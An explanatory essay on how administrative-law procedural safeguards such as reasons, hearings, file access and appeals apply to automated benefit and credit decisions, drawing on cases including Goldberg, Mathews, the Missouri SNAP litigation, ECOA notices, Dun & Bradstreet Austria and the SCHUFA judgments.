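# What procedural safeguards in human bureaucracies suggest for AI decision pipelines

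## What are procedural safeguards, and where does automation touch them?

Procedural safeguards are legal duties that govern how an official reaches a decision, rather than what the official decides. They are part of administrative law, which controls government agencies, and they matter because agencies settle many questions without a trial, such as who gets a disability pension, who keeps a licence and who must repay a benefit. A claimant who meets every condition for a benefit has a substantive right to it. A claimant may also have a procedural right to see the evidence and answer it before the payments stop, whether or not the answer succeeds. In the United States, the constitutional version is due process, the rule that government may not take life, liberty or property without fair procedure. Computers now carry out some or all of the steps in many of these decisions, but the duties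 developed around human officials.

Five safeguards provide most of the procedural protection. The duty to give reasons requires an agency to tell the person which facts and which rule led to its decision. File access gives the person the right to see the evidence and methods behind the decision. A hearing lets the person put their side to whoever decides, aloud or in writing. An appeal takes the decision to someone else with the power to change it. Notice and comment requires an agency to publish a proposed general rule and consider the public's written responses before adopting it. These safeguards depend on one another. A hearing helps little if the person doesn't know what they have to answer, and someone appealing an unexplained decision has to guess what to challenge.

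Lawyers defend these duties on four grounds. The first is accuracy, since the person affected often knows facts that the official lacks. The second is respect, because someone about to lose something important should get to speak, whether or not it changes the outcome. Third, the duties discipline officials, who have less room for haste or spite when they must write down their reasons and show them to a reviewer. Fourth, people may accept a loss more readily after a fair process, though this is an empirical claim and not an obvious one. A process can serve one of these aims without serving the others. For example, a program that makes fewer mistakes than a caseworker improves accuracy but may do nothing for respect.

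### Goldberg and Mathews

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) set the most demanding American standard for a hearing. Twenty New York City residents had lost welfare payments or were about to. The city had cut off one of them, Juan DeJesus, for refusing drug rehabilitation, though he said he did not use drugs. After the residents sued, the city adopted a procedure in which a caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility first discussed it with the recipient. If a supervisor agreed with the caseworker, the city sent the recipient a letter with reasons. The recipient then had seven days to ask a higher official for a review and could submit a written statement. If that official sided with the caseworker, aid stopped at once, and a full hearing with witnesses came only afterwards.

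The Court had no quarrel with the letter. What it rejected was a process in which the recipient could not appear before the deciding official, speak, or question adverse witnesses. Many recipients could not write effectively, and the Court did not trust the caseworker who had gathered the facts against them to present their side. It therefore required:

- timely notice with reasons
- a chance to give evidence orally and confront witnesses
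- a lawyer, if the recipient wanted to bring one
- an impartial decision maker
- a decision resting only on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing
- a statement of the reasons and of the evidence relied on

The right to see the file followed from the right to confront witnesses, because the government must disclose the evidence it uses so that the individual can show it to be untrue. The state had to provide all this before cutting off aid, since stopping aid during a dispute could take away "the very means by which to live while he waits". Justice Black dissented, objecting that the state would have to keep paying people to whom it owed nothing, and that no one could tell from the majority's weighing of interests what later cases would require.

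Six years later the Court supplied a method. The case was *Mathews v. Eldridge*, and the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints the opinion. Eldridge drew disability benefits for chronic anxiety and back strain. A state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and then wrote to him with a tentative finding, and reasons, that his disability had ended. He disputed it by letter and lost his benefits. He wanted a *Goldberg* hearing first. The Court told judges to weigh three things:

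1. the private interest that the decision affects
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away wrongly, together with the probable value of additional or different safeguards
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that more procedure would cost

The Court ruled against Eldridge, relying on judgment rather than calculation, though others have since put numbers into the test. It thought losing disability benefits would usually hurt less than losing welfare, because disability benefits do not depend on poverty, but it conceded that a final decision took more than a year. On the risk of error, it noted that these cases turn mostly on medical reports, which can be assessed well in writing. Eldridge's supporters pointed to the rate of reversals on appeal, which ranged from 3.3 percent overall to 58.6 percent of appealed reconsideration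 decisions, depending on which decisions were counted. The Court declined to treat that rate as controlling, partly because claimants could add new evidence at later stages. It also expected higher costs, since nearly everyone would ask for a hearing if benefits continued until it was over.

In *Mathews*, the Court did not require a prior hearing, partly because Eldridge had other safeguards. He could see his whole file, and he received the agency's tentative reasons in time to answer them. If a computer system makes the file unreadable or the reasons uninformative, that part of the argument for skipping the hearing no longer holds.

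### One person's case and everyone's rule

Both decisions concern adjudication, which means deciding the case of one named person. Rulemaking means adopting a general rule that will govern many cases. An agency adjudicates when it decides whether a particular widow has more than $2,000 in savings, and she can bring her bank statements to a hearing on that question. Setting the $2,000 limit is rulemaking. The argument about the limit would be the same at every hearing, so it makes more sense for the public to have it once, before the agency adopts the rule.

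The legal scholar Danielle Citron's influential argument in *Technological Due Process* (2008) builds on this division of labour. She describes hearings and public rulemaking as making up for each other's limits, since hearings allow focused advocacy and rulemaking allows broad participation. An agency that has settled a policy through rulemaking need not reopen it for each claimant, which is fair as long as the agency applies the same rule the public saw.

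### The decision pipeline

A decision pipeline is the series of steps from collecting data to sending a notice and handling an appeal. For example, a hypothetical agency that pays housing benefit might use one to catch overpayments.

1. The agency collects data: wage records from the tax office, an address, the claimant's own form. File access attaches here. A wrong wage record is cheap to fix at this point if the claimant can see it.
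2. A rule or model turns the data into a result, such as an amount or a risk score. General policy sits at this step, so this is where notice and comment belongs. File access attaches again, this time to the method.
3. A threshold turns the score into an action: suspend payment above 0.8, say. The number looks technical, but it fixes how many honest claimants the agency will trouble in order to catch one dishonest one. It is as much a policy choice as a savings limit, and deserves comment for the same reason.
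4. An official may check the result before it takes effect. A prior hearing, where the law requires one, belongs here, and the claimant needs at least tentative reasons by then.
5. A notice tells the claimant the outcome. The duty to give reasons attaches to it.
6. An appeal reopens the decision. The reviewer needs access to every earlier step, because a reviewer who sees only the score can do little more than agree with it.

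Three kinds of automation can sit inside this chain, and they strain the safeguards in different places.

Hard-coded rules are instructions that a programmer writes in advance, such as "if savings exceed the limit, refuse". Someone with the code and enough patience can compare it with the statute, but they may not do so. Citron and Calo (2020), in *The Automated Administrative State*, recount that Colorado's benefits system decided cases under more than 900 rules that had never gone through notice and comment. It ended public health insurance for breast cancer patients based on income and asset limits that no federal or state law authorised. It also required staff to ask applicants whether they were "beggars".

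Statistical scores come from a model trained on past cases to find which features tend to go with an outcome. Coglianese (2021) imagines a system that imports a claimant's medical records and works out whether the claimant meets a set probability threshold for disability benefits. Nobody wrote a rule about this claimant's combination of features, so an official who must give reasons cannot quote a rule and apply it to the facts, and has to work backwards from the result.

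Language models, which learn from large bodies of text to produce new text, can read a file of letters and medical notes, summarise it, recommend an outcome and draft the decision. They can therefore play a part in almost any step, including the human check and the appeal if the official reads the model's summary instead of the file. The typical complaint about the other two kinds of system is that their notices contain no explanation. A language model can easily produce fluent reasons for any outcome, but those reasons may not be what produced it.

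### Citron's argument

When a rule is built into software, writing the software both sets the policy and decides the cases. Citron argues that automated systems thus combine rulemaking with adjudication, without the safeguards of either. Programmers inevitably alter rules when they translate them into code, and the public, elected officials and courts cannot review the changes. In individual cases, notices explain too little for people to prepare an answer, and hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right, which psychologists call automation bias.

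Citron adds that the *Mathews* test works poorly for software because finding out how a program makes decisions has a high fixed cost, while the benefit accumulates in small amounts over many cases. Suppose it costs $300,000 to establish how a program calculates a benefit, and the program underpays 5,000 people by $400 each. The inquiry looks unjustified when compared with one claimant's $400 loss, but it costs much less than the $2 million that all the claimants have lost. A court could reply that judges applying *Mathews* must already consider "the generality of cases", which seems right, but the person in front of the judge usually has one claim and no way of knowing about the other 4,999.

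Citron proposes relying less on claimants to fight their own cases and more on officials to test the system itself, which is a form of audit. The Colorado episode closely fits her diagnosis, as does the later one in Arkansas, where officials admitted in court that they did not know how their program for setting disabled people's care hours worked. But both failures are American and came to light because people challenged them, so they cannot show how common the problem is.

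### The same questions in other legal systems

*Automated Administrative Decisions and Comparative Studies* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026) explains the method of a comparative project in the *Italian Journal of Public Law*. The team put six general questions and seven hypothetical cases to experts on eleven legal systems: Italy, France, Germany, Spain, Austria, Estonia, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the European Union, China and the United States. The experts discussed the cases together in Rome in April 2024, changed them until each was possible in every system, and finished their reports at the end of that year. The Italian and American experts updated theirs in October 2025.

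The results bear on both halves of Citron's claim. In the concluding chapter of *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, Ferrari Zumbini reports that none of the legal systems studied exempts a machine's decision from judicial review. Nearly all of them would also treat an unexplained refusal as unlawful, as when an online platform tells a hypothetical applicant only that he is not entitled to a bonus. The safeguards of adjudication therefore survive automation in law, and Citron's argument, to the extent that it holds, describes practice.

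Automation strengthens the role of rulemaking. Ferrari Zumbini finds that discretion moves to an earlier stage, from the official who handles a case to the people who configure the system. An agency that automates a hospital waiting list must decide once, for every patient, how to weigh age against severity. A contractor's technician configuring a bus-routing system may end up choosing between shorter journeys and wider coverage, perhaps without noticing that this is a political choice. Countries respond differently. Since 2017 Germany has allowed full automation only where the official would have had no discretion. English courts may strike down a policy so rigid that it prevents the case-by-case judgment a statute requires.

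The method also mainly captures law on paper, since experts were mostly predicting how their legal systems would treat hypothetical cases. Practice can differ widely from written law, as it does in China. The country's data-protection law gives people rights to transparency and explanation, even against the state. Yet Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions*, found no case of a citizen suing the government there over an automated decision. In June 2022 officials in Henan province gave hundreds of people a red health code, which barred them from travelling, because they planned to protest over a bank fraud.

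### Why private lenders are different

A private bank that refuses a loan can do as much harm as an agency that stops a benefit, but the American constitutional cases do not apply to the bank, because due process constrains "governmental decisions" (*Mathews*). A loan applicant also usually lacks an entitlement like the one in *Goldberg*, where a statute promised welfare to everyone who qualified.

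Legislatures have filled part of the gap with two kinds of statute. Consumer-credit laws regulate how lenders deal with applicants. In the United States, they require a lender that refuses an applicant to give an adverse action notice stating the reasons. Data-protection laws regulate the processing of personal information, and Ferrari Zumbini notes that their rules on automated decisions bind both private companies and public bodies. The best known of these rules is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law is very similar. These articles give people rights against decisions that a machine makes alone, while an American lender must give reasons whether a loan officer or a model rejected the application.

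## Did these safeguards protect people when humans decided?

People complained of unexplained refusals and unreachable officials long before agencies bought decision software. To judge automation, we therefore need to know how accurate and consistent human decisions were when reasons, hearings and appeals were all in place. Much of the evidence comes from American benefit and asylum agencies, which decide huge numbers of similar cases and record the outcomes. It shows that human decisions were much less accurate and consistent than a reader of *Goldberg* would expect.

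### An experiment at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears appeals from veterans whom the Department of Veterans Affairs has denied disability compensation or other benefits. Veterans who lose there can appeal to a specialised federal court, which may send the case back to the Board. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019), some 90 judges decided about 50,000 cases a year, more than 425,000 were waiting, and a disputed claim took seven years on average. The department's inspector general estimated that 7 percent of the cases the benefits office counted as resolved in one quarter of 2016 had ended because the veteran died.

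In 1998 the Board began a quality review programme in which full-time staff attorneys read a random sample of draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memorandum so the judge could correct the draft before issuing it. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues tested the programme on more than 500,000 cases in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020). David Ames had once run the review office and had come to suspect its work was not helping veterans.

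The test is credible because the Board chose 5 to 10 percent of drafts at random for review, so the reviewed and unreviewed cases were alike on average in everything except the review. If the attorneys had chosen which drafts to read, they would probably have picked the difficult ones. Difficult cases are more likely to come back from court, so review might have looked useless or even harmful when it was helping. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper by the same team, found that review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals, with estimates precise enough to make a sizeable benefit unlikely.

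The comparison would miss any improvement the two groups shared, such as judges writing every draft more carefully because any draft might be picked for review. The court's record makes such an improvement hard to believe. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as free of error, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them. Veterans choose which decisions to appeal, and the court can send a case back for a poor explanation even when the result was right, so this does not mean that three-quarters of all the Board's decisions were wrong. But the figure is difficult to reconcile with the 91 to 95 percent accuracy rate that the Board had been reporting for over a decade.

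Ho and colleagues trace the failure to that accuracy rate. The Board used the same sample to correct errors and to calculate the rate for Congress, and the rate looked better when reviewers recorded fewer errors. Ho and colleagues conclude that the programme's ineffectiveness was "likely by design". *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony from Congress's audit agency, describes the later process. Reviewers looked only for errors the Board called "undebatable", a majority of the reviewing attorneys and their chief had to agree on each one, and the judge could then leave the draft unchanged. Over the previous three fiscal years, the court had returned about 80 percent of the decisions veterans appealed, often because the Board had explained its findings inadequately. Board officials said they had not fully analysed why.

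### The errors that nobody appeals

Jerry Mashaw, a law professor who studied Social Security disability claims, argued in a 1974 article on "the management side of due process" and in his book *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983) that courts relied too much on individual appeals to ensure accuracy. According to the summary of his argument in *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026), appeals are burdensome, so they reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors. On this view, fairness, accuracy and timeliness depend on how the agency manages all its claims, and continuous monitoring protects claimants more reliably than correcting individual cases afterwards.

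Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims and wrongly refuses 10,000 of them. If one in ten of those people appeals, and the appeal judges get every case right, 1,000 people receive their benefit and 9,000 don't. Cutting wrongful refusals from 10 percent of claims to 9 percent would help as many people as the entire appeal system, and sooner. Appeals also miss errors in claimants' favour, since claimants have no reason to contest them.

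For those who did appeal, the outcome depended on which judge heard the case. *Need Like Cases Be Decided Alike?* (1983), a review essay on Mashaw's book, discusses the judges who heard disability appeals and reversed about half of the refusals that reached them. An earlier study by Mashaw and his co-workers found that this rate resulted in substantial part from differences in how individual judges approached their cases. The rate alone would not show this, because judges might also reverse about half of the refusals if only borderline cases reached them.

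Mashaw proposed that the agency manage its own accuracy through clearer rules and systematic checking. The veterans' experiment also casts doubt on that remedy, because the Board's programme was internal quality control of roughly the kind he recommended, and it had no measurable effect. I don't think the general proposal can be rescued by arguing that the Board never really tried it because the programme served a reporting target. Any agency that measures itself for its funders will be tempted to do the same. Ames and colleagues take a similar view and argue for combining outside intervention, oversight by the people affected and internal management.

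### Who decides, and who has a lawyer

Asylum cases show the same dependence on the individual judge, with more at stake. *Refugee Roulette* (Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag, 2007) analysed decisions at four levels of the American asylum system, including 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. An applicant's chances varied strongly with the judge's gender and earlier career. *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience* (Pickens, 2019) charts the study's figures, which show that female judges granted asylum in 54 percent of cases and male judges in 37 percent. Judges who had worked for a non-governmental organisation granted it more often than their colleagues, and former government lawyers less often.

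Judges' refusal rates differ partly because their cases differ. *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges*, from TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, reports that judges refused 93 percent of Guatemalan applicants whose best language was Kekchi but 57 percent of those who spoke Mam. A judge in a city where Kekchi speakers have settled will therefore look harsher than a judge elsewhere. Comparing judges within one court, where clerks assign cases at random, removes most of this problem, but large differences remain.

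The government knew about the disparity and tried to reduce it. In August 2006 the attorney general ordered the immigration courts to review TRAC's first findings. Ten years later, TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* reported that outcomes depended on the judge more than before. All these applicants had a right to a hearing and an appeal, but neither safeguard made similar cases end in similar decisions.

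Lawyers appear to make a large difference. *Refugee Roulette* found that judges granted asylum to 45.6 percent of applicants with lawyers and 16.3 percent of those without. The true effect is probably smaller than this gap, because lawyers with limited time take the stronger cases and applicants with more money can hire lawyers. Even so, a safeguard that works mainly for people with lawyers leaves out many of the people *Goldberg* was meant to protect.

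### Food assistance and the Missouri call centres

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income Americans buy food. The federal government pays for the benefits, and the states decide who gets them. Federal reviewers check how well states handle refusals, suspensions and terminations. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2024) put the national error rate at 44.52 percent for fiscal year 2023. The agency's figures for the next year were 43.81 percent nationally and 82.30 percent in Georgia.

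In 44 percent of these cases, the state got the decision or the procedure wrong. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service explains that the rate includes procedural failures, so a correct refusal with a late or unclear notice counts as an error. The rate therefore doesn't show that 44 percent of refused households should have been accepted. The safeguard most often at issue is the simplest one, a letter that tells people what is happening and why.

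An agency can refuse eligible people without assessing their eligibility, as happened in Missouri. Applicants there had to complete an interview within 30 days, usually by telephone. According to the evidence in *Holmes v. Knodell* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, 2024), Mary Holmes had throat cancer and no internet access. She paid a relative to drive her to a state office, where staff told her they were not doing interviews. On one call she heard that 472 people were ahead of her and waited two hours. The next day, 692 people were ahead of her. The state then refused her application because she had not been interviewed.

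Two simple pieces of automation caused the harm, and no statistical model scored Holmes. One refused every application that lacked an interview after 30 days, whatever the applicant had done to get one. The other managed the telephone queue. Once the queue passed a set length, it ended a call if the estimated wait plus two hours ran past closing time. In the first half of 2023 the centres closed at six but routinely began turning callers away by two. In July the system turned away 64,053 calls to the interview line, and more than half of that month's application refusals were for missed interviews. Over the year there were almost 60,000 such refusals.

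Daw and colleagues built a mathematical model of these queues from the court records. The standard staffing formula for call centres assumes that callers who hang up are gone for good, but people who need food call again, so today's backlog adds to tomorrow's calls. One centre received about 2,930 calls a day, and by the model's estimate only about 620 came from new applicants. Keeping the average wait there under a minute would take 125 staff according to the standard formula and 194 according to the new model. The centre had 52. The standard formula's largest shortfall was 84 percent, but that was at a small centre whose waiting times it could not reproduce, and at another centre the two methods nearly agreed.

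When a centre is overloaded and the queue has settled, the model implies a simple balance:

people lost per day = new applicants per day − (successful interviews per day ÷ interviews each person needs while on the programme)

Suppose a centre completes 500 successful interviews a day and each person needs two, one to join and one to renew. It can then take on 250 new people a day, so if 300 apply, 50 will drop out. Their patience affects how long the queue gets and who drops out, but not how many. The paper calls this "emergent arbitrariness" because no rule selects the people who drop out. The records did not track repeat callers, so the estimated size of the effect depends on assumptions about how often people ring back.

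According to the model, Missouri could bring waits below two minutes without extra staff by cutting the length of calls by 75 percent or by asking people to renew once a year instead of every six months. The paper also cites field experiments in which modest changes helped. Flexible interviews in Los Angeles raised approvals by 6 percent, and text-message reminders in Boulder County, Colorado, made people 10 percent more likely to complete the interview. Missouri's interviews were officially flexible too, but that is of little use to people who can't get through by phone.

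### What the courts changed in Missouri

Holmes and her two fellow applicants got interviews and benefits soon after joining the lawsuit. Their lawyers also gave the state the names of just over three dozen other people who could not get through, and the state promptly scheduled interviews for them.

For everyone else, progress was slow. The district court ruled against the state in May 2024. NCLEJ, the legal nonprofit that represents the applicants, reported in *Missouri is still illegally denying food assistance despite court order* that in March 2025 the average wait on the interview line was still 49 minutes and the system cut off more than 50,000 calls. In May 2025 the court ordered the state to answer 90 percent of callers within 20 minutes and added more than two dozen other requirements. That September, missed interviews still accounted for 37 percent of refusals, according to NCLEJ's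 *SNAP Advocates Defend Victories in Lawsuit Over Missouri SNAP Dysfunction* (2025). This was lower than in July 2023, but the share fluctuates, so comparing two months cannot show that the court caused the fall.

In August 2026 an appeals court upheld the constitutional ruling but threw out the accompanying order, which covered every applicant in the state. In *Holmes v. Bax*, Judge Shepherd (2026) applied the *Mathews* test and held that a hearing after the refusal was not enough when the benefit was food. The court told the district judge to consider a narrower order if any order proved necessary. It also held that applicants cannot sue to enforce the federal statute's requirement of "timely, accurate, and fair service".

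The law therefore fits the problem badly, because it gives each applicant a right to a usable interview when the fault lay in a queue they all shared. A court can order the state to interview Holmes, but that moves her to the front of the queue without shortening it. Mashaw's point about management applies to remedies as much as to errors.

### Too little procedure, or too much?

This evidence could mean that agencies need stronger procedural duties. In the Missouri appeal, Holmes and another applicant, Denise Davis, won only on their due process claim. The third applicant, Andrew Dallas, who has epilepsy, won under disability law because the state had not helped him with its paperwork. The lawsuit also made public the call data that Daw and colleagues used.

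Critics of procedure interpret similar evidence differently. Legal scholar Nicholas Bagley argues in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019) that lawyers add procedures to make agencies accountable without asking whether the procedures work. Each new requirement takes staff time, delays action, and gives well-funded opponents another chance to block a decision. Jennifer Pahlka, founder of the civic technology group Code for America, makes a related argument in *Recoding America* (2023). She describes a claims processor at California's unemployment agency who was still "the new guy" after 17 years because the accumulated rules took decades to master.

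Missouri gives the critics a good example. Its interview was a procedure meant to let applicants explain their circumstances and learn what the rules meant, but it became the most common reason for refusing them. Requiring fewer renewals would have helped more people than adding another right of appeal. But abolishing the hearing after a refusal would not have got any more calls answered. The critique is strongest against steps that everyone must complete before getting help and procedures that organised interests can use to stall a rule. It is much weaker against a claimant's right to challenge a refusal.

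The worry about organised interests has the most support in the case of public comment. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments. Agencies changed their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but did not appear to do so for other groups. Comments can therefore change rules, but the people most affected by a rule on benefits are among the least likely to comment.

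Appeals have the clearest record of changing individual outcomes, since judges reversed about half of the disability refusals that reached them. Written reasons gave the veterans' court something to check, but the court repeatedly found them inadequate and the Board did not learn to write better ones. Hearings show people respect by letting them speak to the person deciding, but asylum applicants' outcomes still depended heavily on who was assigned their case. There is no comparable measurement for file access. Its benefit is hard to separate from that of the hearing or appeal in which someone uses the file, and often from that of the lawyer who knows what to look for in it.

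## What must a person be told when a loan or benefit is refused?

A refusal letter is least useful when it gives only the outcome. A better one names the factors that counted against the applicant, such as a short credit history. It might also give the figures behind the decision, so the applicant can spot errors, or explain how much each factor mattered. As of late 2026, American law requires lenders to name the factors. Federal courts have required Florida to give the figures when it ends people's health coverage because of their income, and European law can require a company to explain how it weighed the data.

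### What American lenders must say

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is a 1974 law against discrimination in lending. Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022) lists the grounds on which a lender may not discriminate, including race, religion, sex, age and income from public assistance. In 1976, Congress added a duty to give reasons. This duty makes it harder for a lender to hide a forbidden reason, but lenders must give applicants reasons whether or not the applicants suspect discrimination.

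Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applies to any business that regularly takes part in credit decisions. The lender generally must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, its adverse action notice must either state the reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them.

A lender's reasons for refusal must be specific. Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) explains that a lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. But the official commentary on Regulation B does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the applicant hadn't lived at the address long enough. The commentary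 also says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

For lenders that use a points system, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Either way, it reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose the pass mark is 200:

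| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 70 | 72 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 35 | 50 |
| Income | 40 | 42 | 50 |
| Existing debts | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 180 | 202 | 232 |

This applicant falls furthest short on payment history (10 points) when compared with people who just passed, but on length of credit history (20 points) when compared with all applicants. A notice citing payment history suggests paying bills on time, while one citing length of credit history suggests waiting a few years. Either notice would be lawful, and an applicant who received one would not know that the other was possible.

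### Complex models and the withdrawn guidance

A machine-learning model may not give each factor a fixed number of points, because the effect of one factor can depend on the others. Goodwin notes that lenders and even a model's developers may not fully understand its outputs. In May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, announced a circular confirming that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). Cooley adds that a lender cannot excuse itself by saying that its technology is too complicated. On this reading, a lender can't lawfully use a model to refuse people if the lender is unable to explain the refusals.

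Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for refusal, and a lender might tick whichever comes closest. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that ticking a listed reason does not satisfy the law unless it accurately and specifically identifies the real one. For example, if a model rejected someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be good enough.

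The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* quotes Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director, as saying that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that the bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents during its review. The circulars only interpreted the law, so ECOA and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. Lenders now have less cause to expect the CFPB to enforce this requirement.

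States can enforce the duty to explain a refusal. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company that used models to decide who could borrow and at what price. The state alleged, among other things, that Earnest sent inaccurate adverse action notices and so prevented applicants from understanding their own creditworthiness (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

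The faulty notices may have had little to do with model complexity. ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) describes a three-stage algorithmic process with "knockout rules". One automatically refused applicants because of their immigration status, a reason a lender could explain in a sentence. National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI Based Fair Lending Violations* attributes the faulty notices to limits in the system's design and says staff could allegedly override the models without any written policy. A notice will be wrong if the software that writes it never receives the real reason, whether that reason came from a model, a simple rule or an employee.

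Earnest settled, so no court tested these allegations. The payment also covered other practices, notably the use of a school's average loan default rate, which the attorney general said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. It is therefore hard to tell from the settlement how much a lender would pay for an inaccurate notice alone.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

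In Europe, the right to reasons comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them. If a machine alone made a decision with serious effects, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". They must request this information, whereas an American lender must send its notice unprompted.

The European Union's Court of Justice explained what counts as meaningful information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated CK as not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK a better explanation. The city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided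 the company had already said enough, so CK went back to court.

The Court held that CK could demand a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to CK's data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would meet that standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

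A counterfactual explanation is most useful to someone who wants to qualify next time. Suppose a company tells a customer that she would have been approved with two fewer credit applications in the past year. She now knows to apply for credit less often. But if her file also contains a default that belongs to someone with a similar name, the explanation gives her no reason to look for it. To correct the record, she needs to know which data the company used.

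Dun & Bradstreet had objected that a fuller explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. It also ruled out national laws, such as Austria's, that deny access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

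### The SCHUFA judgments

German courts have been working out what these principles mean for SCHUFA, the country's dominant credit bureau. According to Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, SCHUFA estimates how likely a person is to pay by comparing their data with groups of people who had similar data in the past. The data include past defaults, recent credit applications, credit in use, length of credit history and sometimes the person's address.

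Blasek (2025), in slides for a German conference, reported that people who asked about their credit scores used to receive general information, the scores themselves and a rough description of the method, such as "logistic regression". They were not told which data went into the calculation or how much weight each item had. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A bureau that uses it already has the weights as a list of numbers and could disclose them without technical difficulty. The obstacle was secrecy towards the public, since the German credit bureau SCHUFA did disclose its method to the supervisory authority.

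Lower courts disagreed about what people could demand. In April 2025 LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court, ordered a credit bureau to explain which data had affected a score and with what weight, and held that business secrecy was no defence. Two months later OLG Nürnberg (2025), an appeal court, required the consumer to prove that an automated decision had taken place. The bureau did not have to help, because it could not see into the lender's decision process either. This matters because the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

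On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four SCHUFA cases together (I ZR 227/25 to 230/25). Each claimant had received a letter in 2023 listing their stored data, the scores SCHUFA had sent to businesses over the past year, and a risk rating for each type of data. They wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the scores, and a Dresden appeal court had ruled at least partly in their favour.

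SCHUFA won all four appeals, but its main defence failed. According to Rijo, the court held that SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings if the score really decided whether a bank or shop would deal with the person. SCHUFA cannot refuse to explain simply by calling the method a business secret. The court also named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

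The claimants lost for narrower reasons. The Dresden court must now examine whether each score was decisive, and the claimants must rewrite two requests that were too vague. The Federal Court also doubted whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers and does not send to lenders. That doubt makes legal sense, because a bank cannot base a refusal on a score it does not receive, but it may leave people with no right to an explanation of the score they know best.

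Meanwhile, SCHUFA launched a new score in 2026, according to BIIA's *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025*, after introducing an online account in December 2025 where people can see their data. SCHUFA had said the score would range from 100 to 999 points and be based on twelve criteria, which people could follow and add up themselves. If it works as announced, someone could check that a recent house move had lowered their score by the stated number of points, but not whether a move should lower it that much. The new score does not help the four claimants, who want explanations of scores that SCHUFA issued under the old system.

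### Florida's Medicaid letters

Medicaid is public health insurance for people with low incomes. When pandemic-era protections ended in 2023, states resumed removing people who no longer qualified. In three months, Florida told more than 182,000 people they were losing coverage, according to the National Health Law Program's *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*. Several families sued over the letters, which the state's computer system generated.

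In January 2026 Judge Marcia Morales Howard ruled that Florida's Medicaid termination letters violated due process. In her 273-page decision, she called them "vague, confusing and often incorrect and misleading" (WLRN, *Court rules Florida Medicaid termination letters fly in face of federal law*, 2026). The letters did not mention household size or show how the state had calculated income (National Health Law Program, *Case Explainer*, 2026). At times the state's own employees could not tell whose coverage was ending or why, according to Venkatasubban (*Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional*, 2026).

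A family would need those missing figures to find a mistake. Suppose the monthly income limit is $2,100 for a household of two and $2,650 for a household of three, and a mother with two children earns $2,400. If the system has no record of her new baby, it will count two people and end the coverage. A letter saying her income is too high will seem plausible because she recently got a raise. If the letter includes "household size: 2", she will see the error at once.

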